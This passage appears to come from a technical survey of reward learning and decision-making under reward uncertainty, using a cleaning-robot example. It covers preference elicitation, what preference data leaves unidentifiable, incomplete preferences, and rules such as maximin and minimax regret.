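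The user cannot notice differences below ε, which limits how accurate the weights can be. Suppose ε is 0.6 minutes and the search starts at *q* = 0.5. To the user with *w* = 0.5, the mixture is worth 2.5, only half a minute more than C. They call the two indistinguishable, the search stops, and the system calculates *w* = 0.75. The user would give the same answer if asked again, or if asked about any other *q* between 0.28 and 0.52. If the threshold were perfectly sharp, the system could locate both ends of this range and take the midpoint, 0.4, which is the correct value. Real people's thresholds are unlikely to be sharp enough for this.

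Such errors matter most when two basis policies have nearly proportional totals, because a small error in a ratio can then change the weights drastically. One version of the method therefore ignores directions in which no policy's totals extend further than some distance δ. This loses at most on the order of δ in value, because weights in those directions hardly affect any policy's value. In the other directions, the error can be on the order of ε/δ². The sum of these two errors is smallest when δ is close to the cube root of ε, so for a fixed number of objectives, the method guarantees that the final policy loses at most on the order of ε^(1/3) compared with the best policy. A user who noticed differences 1,000 times smaller would improve this guarantee only tenfold. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better guarantee is possible.

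### Reward functions that fit the same data

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) ask how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data. They treat a source of data as a function *f* from a reward function to the data it would produce. For error-free comparisons of trajectories, *f*(*r*) is the complete ranking of trajectories by their total reward under *r*. If *f*(*r*) = *f*(*r*′), no amount of data from that source can distinguish *r* from *r*′. The function *f* sorts reward functions into groups with the same output, and unlimited data reveals only which group contains the true one.

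Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same, called the invariances of the data source. A use of the reward function, such as computing an optimal policy, also has invariances. The remaining uncertainty is harmless for that use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

One important invariance is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* to

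*r*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ·Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose a robot is either on the floor or at its dock, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot earns 1 for each step of cleaning on the floor and 0 for everything else. We assign the dock a potential of 5 and the floor a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean on the floor | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
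| Move from floor to dock | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Move from dock to floor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

Shaping adds nothing to the total reward for docking, although the shaped rewards look like those of a user who loves to see the robot dock. Docking and coming straight back earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, the same as before. Docking and staying there forever earns 4.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is also 0. The penalties for staying in a state or leaving it cancel the reward for entering it. The total for any endless trajectory therefore changes only by the potential of its starting state, which is zero for trajectories that start on the floor.

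The same cancellation occurs when the next state depends on chance. Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the average potential of the starting states, which follows from the bookkeeping rule for visit frequencies, so the ranking of policies does not change. A plain bonus for being at the dock does not cancel in this way.

The next table shows Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data. "Noisy" means the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β. A clip is a stretch of behaviour of any length, and a transition is a step from one state to another by a particular action. "Matched shaping" is potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state.

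| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Matched shaping; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards; in some MDPs, everything about their sizes except their order and which are zero; rewards for impossible transitions |
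| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least matched shaping, scale and rewards for unreachable transitions; possibly more |
| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | Matched shaping, scale and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| A policy whose mistakes follow a Boltzmann model | Any potential shaping; redistribution between possible next states |

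Noisy comparisons determine more than error-free ones, for the same reason they could distinguish the prizes of 9 and 11, and this again depends on the exact form of the noise. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined.

The result for noisy clips also requires comparisons between clips of different lengths, including between a single step and an empty clip. If all clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward changes all their totals equally, so the answers can't determine the constant. This matters when a task can end, because a larger constant makes it more attractive to keep going. To compensate for this missing information, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 chosen pairs of clips, labelled with simulated answers, to each data set from their delivery game. Models based on partial return then learned reward functions that led to near-optimal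 behaviour more often.

Starting states also affect what the data can reveal. If every trajectory starts on the floor, no comparison of whole trajectories can detect the dock's potential of 5. If some start at the dock, shaping lowers their totals by 5 relative to the others, and a user's comparisons between trajectories with different starts can reveal this difference.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) adds comparisons of two policies to this kind of analysis. Each answer gives only the sign of *r*·(*f* − *g*), where *f* and *g* are the two policies' visit frequencies. Unlimited error-free comparisons, including those between randomised policies, determine *r* up to scale and potential shaping, except in states that no policy reaches. The potentials can differ between starting states because all policies begin with the same distribution over them.

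Demonstrations can leave much more undetermined. A perfect demonstration of policy B by the robot's user would show only that *w* is between 0.5 and 1.25. If the system sees trajectories rather than the whole policy, it also learns little about states that the demonstrator avoids. The rewards there can be almost anything, as long as entering those states remains unattractive.

The demonstrator may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner whose average loss per step shrinks to zero over time. It proves that no method of predicting the rewards can bring the average prediction error to zero for every such learner. An observer can still learn to act well by copying the learner's most recent action in each state. If the learner instead makes mistakes according to a Boltzmann model, and its estimates converge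 to the truth, the observer can also learn how much the actions differ in value. As with comparisons, this extra information comes from assuming that mistakes follow a known pattern.

Redistribution between next states, the last row of the table, is possible when rewards depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. Rewards of 2 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so the demonstrator behaves identically under both. But in a new flat where the first result is certain, the action is worth 2 under one reward function and 1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed. This ambiguity does not arise if rewards depend only on the state and the action.

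Combining two data sources helps if each rules out reward functions that the other leaves possible. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so collecting data in several environments seems more promising. A designer can also remove much of the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. Potential shaping usually turns such a reward into one that isn't a weighted sum of the same features, so the system can exclude it. This works only if the features include everything that matters to the user.

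### Features missing from the questions or the model

Suppose the robot sometimes scratches the floor, and each scratch is as bad for the user as losing *v* minutes, where *v* is unknown. If the two options in every question involve the same number of scratches, *v* drops out of *r*·(*x* − *y*). A thousand such questions may determine *w* to many decimal places, but the feasible set still contains the whole initial range of *v*. A similar problem arises if two features always change together. If there is always one scratch for every ten units of noise, the answers give information only about the sum *w* + *v*/10, not how it divides between *w* and *v*/10.

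More questions of the same kind won't help, but a single question that varies only scratches would. Shao and colleagues' search for new directions finds such questions when the available policies allow them. They show that taking only the best policy for each objective can miss a direction that another policy would supply. Zilberstein and colleagues go beyond the available policies and ask about hypothetical outcomes, because they want weights that stay useful when those policies change.

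A question can also vary a feature without the user noticing. Suppose a policy causes a crash once in 10,000 runs and the system shows the user 100 random trajectories. The chance that none of them contains a crash is 99 percent, so someone who cares only about safety would see nothing to object to. Shao and colleagues' trajectory sets avoid this if crashes are one of the objectives. The average over each set, weighted by the trajectories' probabilities, exactly matches the policy's average on every objective, so at least one trajectory must contain a crash, with its small probability shown beside it.

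The problem is worse if the model omits the feature. Suppose the user's true *w* is 0.3 and policy A causes scratches that bother them as much as losing 3 minutes. A is then worth 7 − 3 = 4 to them and B is worth 5.8, so they choose B. A system that models only minutes and noise infers from this choice that *w* is at least 0.5. The user also prefers B to C, which is consistent with that inference, and the system ends up with an interval from 0.5 to 1.25 that doesn't contain the true weight.

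This has done no harm so far, because B is the best of the three policies for this user. But suppose a software update lets the robot follow policy A without scratching the floor. The new policy is worth 7 to the user. The system still treats each unit of noise as at least as bad as losing half a minute, so it keeps using B and the user loses 1.2 minutes.

A bound question could expose the mistake. If the system asked whether *w* is at least 0.4, the user would say no, and no weight would fit all the answers. The contradiction wouldn't show that scratches are the cause, and a system with an error model might treat it as an answering error. In Zilberstein and colleagues' user study, the fitted weights contradicted a fifth of the clear preferences that participants later expressed, which could be due to an omitted concern just as well as to carelessness. Skalse and colleagues' results don't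 cover this case, because they assume that the data come from the process in the model.

### Users without a complete preference

So far, we have assumed that for any two options, the user either prefers one or is indifferent, even if the system doesn't know which. Decision theorists call such preferences complete. Some people's preferences may be incomplete. For example, a user might gladly give up 0.8 minutes of saved time to avoid a unit of noise and refuse to give up 1.5 minutes, but have no settled view about amounts in between.

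This user prefers policy B to policy A because B is better at every weight from 0.8 to 1.5. They have no preference between B and C, since B is better at weights below 1.25 and C is better at weights above it. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent user would prefer C if it saved an extra half minute. This user would still have no preference, since at a weight of 0.8 B is worth 3.8 minutes and the improved C only 2.5, while at 1.5 the improved C is still better.

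Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of expected utility for such people. The aim is to find a single utility function that agrees with all the preferences a person does have. For the robot's user, the formula with *w* = 1 is such a function, since it correctly ranks B above A. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, as they do here, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

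A single function necessarily loses information, however. With *w* = 1, the formula also ranks B above C, where the user has no preference, and nothing in the formula shows which of its rankings are genuine. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested something similar in 1944, when they conceded that a person might not always be able to decide between two options, but they didn't work it out. In this representation, a person considers a lottery *p* at least as good as a lottery *q* exactly when

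*E*ₚ[*u*] ≥ *E*_*q*[*u*] for every *u* in the set *U*

Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists whenever the space of prizes is compact, as any finite set of prizes is, and the preference satisfies the independence axiom and a continuity axiom. Independence means that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse a preference. The set is essentially unique. The preference stays the same if we add averages of the set's members to the set, multiply members by positive numbers or add constants to them. For example, the robot's user has the same preferences whether *U* contains only the weights 0.8 and 1.5 or the whole interval between them.

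The user might also be several people. If one member of a household has a weight of 0.8 and another has 1.5, they rank A and B the same way but disagree about how to rank B and C. The preferences they share are therefore incomplete, even though each person's own preferences are complete.

In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) extend the idea to people whose beliefs are also unsettled, using a set of pairs, each a probability distribution and a utility function. They show that averaging these pairs can fail. If two people differ in both their beliefs and their values but agree that one prize is better than another, only their own two pairs respect every strict preference they share, so every compromise between the pairs violates at least one. A household that disagrees about noise and about how likely the robot is to wake the baby could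 be in this position, and a polytope of weights would then be the wrong description.

These theorems derive representations from axioms, so they can't show how common incomplete preferences are. If a user does have them, the set *U* is easy to mistake for a feasible reward set, because with either set one can conclude that the user considers one policy at least as good as another only if every reward function in the set ranks it at least as high. But if the interval from 0.8 to 1.5 represents the system's uncertainty, the user has a particular weight, such as 1.1, and a question would reveal that they already prefer B to C. If the interval represents the user's own incomplete preferences, there is no such preference to reveal. When the user is made to choose anyway, a system that treats the answer as a preference cuts the interval at 1.25 and discards part of a correct description.

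An answer such as "I can't say" also means different things in the two cases. If the user finds B and C nearly tied, a system that receives "too close to call" and uses the earlier margin of 0.6 minutes narrows *w* to between 1.1 and 1.4. If the user has incomplete preferences, the same answer shows that *U* is wide enough to contain weights on both sides of 1.25. The system can distinguish a near tie from a lack of preference by slightly improving one option and asking again, since a small improvement settles only the near tie.

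An error model can hide the problem completely. Suppose the user is repeatedly forced to choose between B and C and picks at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user chooses B half the time only if *w* is exactly 1.25. The posterior therefore concentrates increasingly around that value, and the system becomes nearly certain of a weight that the user doesn't have.

If the system allows for incomplete preferences, it must learn two numbers, the lower and upper ends of the user's interval. When the user can answer "I can't say" to bound questions, eight questions are enough to locate each end to within 0.01, so 16 are enough for both. More questions would locate the ends more precisely, but the interval between 0.8 and 1.5 would remain.

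## Which remaining uncertainty affects the decision

Uncertainty about the reward affects a decision only if the best policy differs between feasible reward functions. Suppose the cleaning robot's user has a weight of 0.9 and has given two exact answers, that *w* is at least 0.5 and that it is below 1.25. The remaining interval covers 37.5 percent of the original range, and its highest weight is two and a half times its lowest. But policy B is best for every weight in the interval, so the robot loses nothing if it stops asking questions.

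A much smaller interval can leave the choice open. If the answers had placed *w* between 1.24 and 1.26, B would be best at one end and C at the other. But the robot would lose little by choosing wrongly, because B and C differ by 4 units of noise, so at a distance of 0.01 from their switching point the better one is ahead by only 0.04 minutes. The width of the interval matters less than whether it contains a switching point and how far it extends beyond that point.

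When many rewards are unknown, a system can check the corners of the feasible polytope instead of looking for switching points along a line. A policy *f* is best for *r* exactly when *r*·(*f* − *g*) ≥ 0 for every other policy *g*. These inequalities define a convex region, so a policy that is best at every corner of the polytope is best everywhere inside it. For the robot, checking 0.5 and 1.25 is enough, but a box with 20 unknown rewards has over a million corners.

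Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, use a condition that leads to a shorter test. A policy is optimal if no change of action in a single state would improve it, and the gain from each change is a linear function of the reward. With 64 states and five actions, only 256 changes need checking. For each one, a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find the largest gain under any feasible reward function. If none of these gains is positive, the remaining uncertainty does not affect the decision.

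### Possibly optimal policies

When no policy is best for every feasible reward function, the system can still narrow the choice to the possibly optimal policies, each of which is best for at least one feasible reward function. It can rule out every other policy, even if it doesn't yet know which policy is best for the user.

The theory of imprecise probability, which studies decisions based on a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, has two tests for discarding options. They carry over to rewards because expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, just as a policy's value is linear in the reward. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the two. Under maximality, a policy survives if no single rival is better under every feasible reward function. Under E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation"), it survives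 only if it is best under at least one. Apart from the treatment of ties, they differ in the order of two phrases:

- Maximality: for every rival *g*, some feasible *r* has *r*·*f* ≥ *r*·*g*.
- E-admissibility: some feasible *r* has *r*·*f* ≥ *r*·*g* for every rival *g*.

E-admissibility is the stricter test and the one that defines possibly optimal policies. To see the difference, suppose the robot can't follow policy B but can follow policy E, which saves 3 minutes and makes 2 units of noise. The weight can be anything from 0 to 2.

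| Policy | Value | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 10*w* | 7.5 | 2 | −5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 − 2*w* | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0 |

E is better than C at weights below 0.5 and better than A at weights above 0.875. Neither rival is better than E at every weight, so E passes maximality. But no weight is both below 0.5 and above 0.875, so at least one rival always beats E, and it fails E-admissibility. E comes closest to being best at a weight of 0.8, where it is 0.6 minutes worse than the best option.

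The two tests agree if the robot can randomise. By following A on a random fifth of days and C on the others, it saves 3.6 minutes and makes 2 units of noise on average, which beats E by 0.6 minutes at every weight. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues credit Walley with the general result that the tests agree when every mixture of the options is also an option and the set of distributions is convex and includes its boundary. The policies of an MDP meet the first condition, and a polytope of rewards meets the second. The difference between the tests therefore matters mainly when the system can only choose from a fixed menu.

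Research on decisions with several objectives draws a similar line. E is Pareto optimal on this menu, because A is noisier and C saves less time. But a graph of minutes against noise would show E below the straight line from C to A. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex coverage set, the part of it that contains the best solutions for linear weights. E belongs only to the former. (Regan and Boutilier call possibly optimal policies "nondominated", a word that other authors use for Pareto optimality.)

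Ruling out E assumes that the user cares about averages. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the utility needn't be a weighted sum. If a lower average cost on any of *K* objectives is always an improvement, some mixture of at most *K* deterministic policies is optimal. But suppose that any clean with more than 2 units of noise wakes the baby. Then the mixture of A and C wakes the baby one day in five, while E never does.

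In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley defends maximality on other grounds. E-admissibility accepts E when the only alternative is A and when the only alternative is C, but rejects it when both are available. Bradley finds this odd, since someone who would choose steak over fish and over chicken should also choose steak when all three are on the menu. The objection is weaker when the user has a definite weight, because no single weight is both high enough for E to beat A and low enough for E to beat C.

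But a policy that is never best can still be a sensible compromise. If the robot must commit to A, C or E without asking further questions or randomising, its regret is at most 7 minutes with E, compared with 8 for C and 12 for A. E is therefore the minimax-regret choice, and Bradley notes the same pattern in a similar example. A system with a fixed menu should not discard policies that are never best before applying such a rule.

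By Troffaes's count, testing 100 options for maximality takes 9,900 linear programs, while testing them for E-admissibility takes 100 somewhat larger ones, so computing time is not a reason to prefer maximality. Interval dominance, a simpler test, takes 200. It discards an option if its highest possible value is below another option's lowest. It is a useful first filter, but it can leave in many inferior options. Between 0.5 and 1.25, A is worth from −2.5 to 5, B from 2 to 5, and C always 2. Interval dominance discards none of them, although B is best throughout.

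A ties with B at exactly 0.5, and C ties with B at 1.25. If the interval includes both ends, all three policies are possibly optimal under Regan and Boutilier's definition, but only B is under Oh and Kim's stricter one. The system can safely drop A and C because B is never worse than either.

### Finding every possibly optimal policy

Let *V*(*r*) be the value of the best policy for the reward function *r*:

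*V*(*r*) = max_*f* *r*·*f*

This function is convex. When a policy is best for the average of two reward functions, its value there is the average of its values under each one, and neither of those can exceed *V* for that reward function. So *V* at the average is at most the average of the two values of *V*. For the robot with policies A, B and C, *V* is 5 at *w* = 0.5 and 2 at *w* = 1.5, which average to 3.5, but it is only 3 at *w* = 1. If the weights 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, the robot gains the difference, 0.5 minutes on average, by learning the weight before it chooses.

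*V* is also piecewise linear, because every reward function has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, and there are finitely many such policies. Each possibly optimal policy gives one linear piece, and the pieces divide the feasible reward set into convex regions. With 64 states and five actions, there are 5⁶⁴ such policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁴, which is far too many to test individually to find these regions.

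The πWitness algorithm, which Regan and Boutilier introduced in 2010, avoids this by building a list one policy at a time. It starts with the best policy for an arbitrary feasible reward function. It then considers small changes to that policy, each of which starts in one state with a different action and follows the original policy afterwards. For each change, a linear program searches for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. Such a reward function is a witness that the list is incomplete. The algorithm adds the best policy for the witness to the list and later examines changes to that policy. It stops when no change to any listed policy has a witness.

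No policy missing from the final list would increase *V* for any reward function. Suppose some reward function *r* had a better policy than any on the list. Then the best listed policy for *r* would not be optimal, and by a standard result about MDPs, one of the small changes would improve it. The changed policy would do better under *r* than every policy on the list, so the linear program would have found a witness.

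Regan and Boutilier tested the algorithm on random MDPs with 64 states. The reward depended on one to four yes/no attributes of the state, and each attribute contributed two unknown numbers. The table shows averages over 20 MDPs of each kind.

| Reward dimensions | Possibly optimal policies | Standard deviation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 seconds |
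| 6 | 760 | 707 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 22 hours |

The number of states had much less effect. With two attributes, increasing it from 4 to 64 raised the average only from 3.5 to 11.3 policies. Yang's picture of plans as a cloud of points in feature space helps to explain this, since only the corners can be optimal. Most of the many points that extra states add fall inside the cloud, while extra features give it more directions in which a point can stick out.

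These counts are a poor guide to other problems. The standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages, and Oh and Kim found far more policies in their own random MDPs. With 64 states, they report an average of 1,252 for three reward dimensions and 10,697 for four, where Regan and Boutilier had found 10. Oh and Kim say they followed the same experimental setup, so the size of the difference suggests that details of how the rewards are generated matter a great deal. In both sets of results, the number of policies grows steeply with reward dimension.

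Oh and Kim's algorithm finds the policies faster by computing the walls around the current policy's region, stepping across each one and solving the MDP on the other side. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, whereas πWitness slows down more as its list grows, because each of its linear programs contains a constraint for every listed policy. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that the search can be even more local. In almost every MDP where any state can be the starting state, neighbouring corners of the Pareto front belong to policies that choose different actions in only one state. After solving a single ordinary MDP, the paper's algorithm can find the other corners by examining policies that differ in this way.

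Many of the possibly optimal policies are best only in a small region, and only by a small amount, so having a large number of them does not mean that a wrong choice would lose much value. In Oh and Kim's largest problems, πWitness needed an average of 72 of the 10,697 policies to compute the minimax regret to within 5 percent. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier measure the loss from using a shorter list by its largest shortfall from *V*. For the robot, a list with only A and C falls furthest short at *w* = 0.8, where both are worth 2 and B is worth 3.8. Their later algorithm checks the corners of the regions, one of which must have the largest shortfall, and adds the best policy for that corner. On random MDPs with 128 states, 500 policies reduced the largest shortfall to less than 1 percent of its initial value.

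Answers also shorten the list of possibly optimal policies, since a policy that is not best anywhere in the feasible set can't be best in a smaller part of it. Regan and Boutilier used this in a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The reward had 12 dimensions, and the system kept fewer than 5 percent of the possibly optimal policies in memory so that it could respond within a second. With a fixed list, its upper bound on regret stopped falling at about 18 percent of the initial value after roughly 40 questions. When it used the ten seconds before each answer to replace policies that were no longer possibly optimal, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

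### When the available policies change

Suppose the robot has settled on B, with *w* known to be between 0.5 and 1.25, and a software update then adds policy D, which saves 9 minutes and makes 7 units of noise. D is worth 9 − 7*w*, which equals B's value at *w* = 2/3. This switching point is inside the interval, so the robot can lose up to 0.5 minutes by keeping B. B is still the best policy for the user with a weight of 0.9, but the two answers aren't enough to establish this.

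The expected loss is smaller. If every weight in the interval is equally likely, D has a 22 percent chance of being better, and keeping B loses 0.06 minutes on average. That hardly justifies another question for a single clean, but if the robot cleans every day, the loss adds up to about 20 minutes a year, so asking whether *w* is at least 2/3 is probably worth the user's time.

Losing an option can make the remaining uncertainty matter more than gaining one does. Adding policies can't make a policy possibly optimal if it wasn't already, so the system needs to compare D only with B. But A and C become relevant again if a fault makes B unavailable and the robot doesn't have D. They are equally good at 0.8, which is well inside the interval, so the two answers that made further questions pointless now leave a substantial risk. The robot could lose up to 3 minutes by choosing C and up to 4.5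 by choosing A.

The answers are still useful after such changes if the system has stored them as limits on *w*. If it has recorded only that B came first, it can't evaluate D. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy consider the opposite case in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, where the policies stay the same but the users differ. They compute an approximate list of possibly optimal policies once and reuse it for each user. To compare two policies, their system first checks whether one is at least as good on every feature, then whether one is at least as good for all feasible weights. It asks the user only if neither check decides between them.

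A system can also prepare for unknown future policies by learning the weights more precisely. If it chooses the best policy for an estimate *ŵ*, then for any menu,

regret ≤ |*w* − *ŵ*| · (difference in noise between the chosen policy and the best one)

This follows because the chosen policy is at least as good at *ŵ*, and the difference in value between two policies changes with *w* at a rate equal to their difference in noise. Suppose no future policy makes more than 10 units of noise. If the system estimates *w* by the midpoint of the interval from 0.5 to 1.25, it can be off by at most 0.375, so its regret is at most 3.75 minutes. Six more questions that each halve the interval would reduce this limit to 0.06 minutes.

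Preparation takes more work when there are more features. Zilberstein and colleagues needed roughly ten times as many questions per person to learn weights for heart allocation as Chajewska and colleagues' program needed to choose a strategy for prenatal diagnosis. The problems differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is little reason to learn more about a patient's weights than a one-off medical decision requires. For heart allocation, however, Zilberstein and colleagues expect the feasible policies to change with the patient population, the supply of donors and clinical practice, and they contrast their approach with studies that only select from a fixed set.

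An intermediate approach is to keep the answers and ask again when the options change. This suits a household robot, whose user is usually available, and it avoids spending time on precision that may never matter. As Li and colleagues point out, preferences may also shift over time, making answers collected far in advance less reliable. Asking again suits heart allocation less well, because reconvening the participants for every policy revision would be difficult. Even there, precise weights help only with the features the questions covered.

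## Rules for choosing a policy under a set of reward functions

A system that must act while several policies are still possibly optimal needs a rule for choosing one. Some rules use only the feasible reward set, while others also need a posterior over it. The rules lead to different policies even for the cleaning robot, whose weight *w* is again between 0 and 2 unless an example changes the range.

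### Maximin

Maximin picks the policy whose worst value over the feasible reward set is highest:

max_*f* min_*r* *r*·*f*

Policies A and B have their lowest values at *w* = 2, where A is worth −10 and B is worth −1. Policy C is worth 2 at every weight, so maximin picks C. The rule needs no probabilities, and it guarantees the user at least 2 minutes of value if the set contains the true reward function.

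This guarantee can greatly reduce the time saved. If noise doesn't bother the user at all, C saves them 2 minutes, while A would have saved 10. Since no policy gains value as *w* rises, maximin picks the policy that is best at the top of the interval, and answers that only raise the bottom can never change its choice. If the user says that *w* is below 1.5, the rule still picks C, although *w* may well be 0.1.

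Grand-Clément proves a general version of this for any feasible reward set that is convex, bounded and includes its boundary:

max_*f* min_*r* *r*·*f* = min_*r* max_*f* *r*·*f*

The right-hand side is the value of the best policy under the least favourable reward function, the one for which the best policy's value is lowest. A maximin policy is therefore always optimal for that single reward function, however unlikely that function is.

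Maximin can also fail to distinguish between policies. Suppose the feasible set includes a user who dislikes the robot so much that every policy is worth −20 to them. The rule is then indifferent between A, B, C and any other policy that is never worth less than −20, because they all have the same worst value. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes the same failure in training, where a few situations in which no policy can do well may hide bad behaviour in the others.

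Worst-case rules are most justified when a poor choice would have serious consequences and nobody has a credible prior. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) wanted to help a Los Angeles agency choose a policy for allocating housing, in a city with over 66,000 homeless people on any night and 22,769 units becoming available in a year. They argue that the recommended policy should have guaranteed performance whatever the agency's preferences are, and that working with a set of possible preferences avoids estimating a distribution over them. They develop their method for both maximin and minimax regret, so their argument doesn't support one over the other.

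Maximin adds a guaranteed minimum value. If a value of zero means that the user would be just as well off with the robot switched off, C can never make them worse off, whereas B can. But the choice of zero has to be meaningful, because it can change which policy maximin picks. Suppose the robot replaces an old vacuum cleaner that made 10 units of noise and saved no time, and the designer measures value as the improvement over it. This adds 10*w* to every policy, so A is now worth 10, B is worth 7 + 6*w* and C is worth 2 + 10*w*. The worst values are 10, 7 and 2, so maximin picks A, even though no user's preference between any two policies has changed.

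### Minimax regret

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

min_*f* max_*r* max_*g* (*r*·*g* − *r*·*f*)

For a fixed policy, regret is the convex function *V*(*r*) minus a linear function of *r*, so it is also convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible polytope. For the robot, only the two ends of the interval need to be checked.

| Policy | Regret at *w* = 0 | Regret at *w* = 2 | Maximum regret |
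|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The rule picks B. Like maximin, it needs only the feasible set, but it guarantees that no other policy would have given the user more than 3 extra minutes, whatever the true weight is. The outcome can still be poor. At *w* = 2, B leaves the user slightly worse off than no cleaning.

Regan and Boutilier trace minimax regret to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They prefer it to maximin because it counts a low value against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward function. A reward function that gives every policy the same low value therefore doesn't affect the choice. Nor does adding a constant to every policy's value, since the constant cancels when one value is subtracted from another. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz,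 Vos and colleagues, 2026) also describes the rule as less conservative than maximin.

Regan and Boutilier compared minimax-regret and maximin policies in simulations with 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and five actions. The minimax-regret policies lost much less value under the true reward function. The comparison is a little unfair to maximin because the true rewards were drawn at random, and random draws seldom produce the worst case that maximin guards against.

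Minimax regret is still sensitive to extremes, which the designer has often guessed. Suppose the designer had set the upper limit on *w* at 4 "to be safe". At *w* = 4, C is worth 2, B −9 and A −30, so the maximum regrets are 32 for A, 11 for B and 8 for C. The rule now picks C, as it does for any upper limit above 3.25, even if nobody believes that a real user has such a weight. A bound question can help here, because a user who can't say whether *w* is at least 1 may easily rule out 3.

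Lutz and colleagues consider a system that can prepare several policies in advance and choose between them once it learns which model is true. In their tests, adding a second policy reduced the maximum regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. If the robot's maker could install two policies and let the user pick one, the best pair would be A and C. Its largest regret is 1.8 minutes, at *w* = 0.8, while any pair that includes B, the best single compromise, can have a regret of 3 minutes.

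### Expected value and the mean reward

With a posterior over reward functions, or a prior if there are no answers yet, the system can pick the policy with the highest expected value. Under a uniform prior from 0 to 2, the mean weight is 1, and policy A is worth 0 on average, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2, so the system picks B. Under a prior with a mean of 0.4, A is worth 6 on average, B is worth 5.4 and C is worth 2, so the system picks A.

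These calculations use only the mean of *w*, and the same shortcut works for any MDP whose transition probabilities are known. Let *r̄* be the mean reward function, found by averaging each *r*(*s*, *a*) over the posterior. If the system will learn nothing more about the reward, its policy cannot vary with *r*, so the visit frequencies *f* are constants and

E[*r*·*f*] = E[Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) · *f*(*s*, *a*)] = Σ E[*r*(*s*, *a*)] · *f*(*s*, *a*) = *r̄*·*f*

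Maximising expected value is therefore the same as solving one ordinary MDP with the reward function *r̄*. The same policy minimises expected regret, because

E[regret(*f*, *r*)] = E[*V*(*r*)] − *r̄*·*f*

and the first term doesn't depend on the policy. Under the uniform prior, E[*V*] is 3.94, so the expected regrets are 3.94 for A, 0.94 for B and 1.94 for C.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result for systems that learn rewards from demonstrations. They also stated it for losses that combine the regrets from all starting states using any *p*-norm, but their proof works only for *p* = 1, which adds the regrets. Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely reward functions. The policy that is best for the mean reward loses 1 from the first state under the first reward function and 1 from the second state under the second.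 An alternative policy loses 1 from the first state and 1.2 from the second under the first reward function, and nothing under the second. Its average total loss is higher, at 1.1 against 1, but the average of its largest loss is lower, at 0.6 against 1. A designer who cares about the worst starting state therefore can't rely on planning with the mean reward.

The condition about learning nothing more also matters because a system that expects another answer before it acts can follow different policies after different answers. The visit frequencies then vary with *r*, so the expectation no longer splits into *r̄* and *f*.

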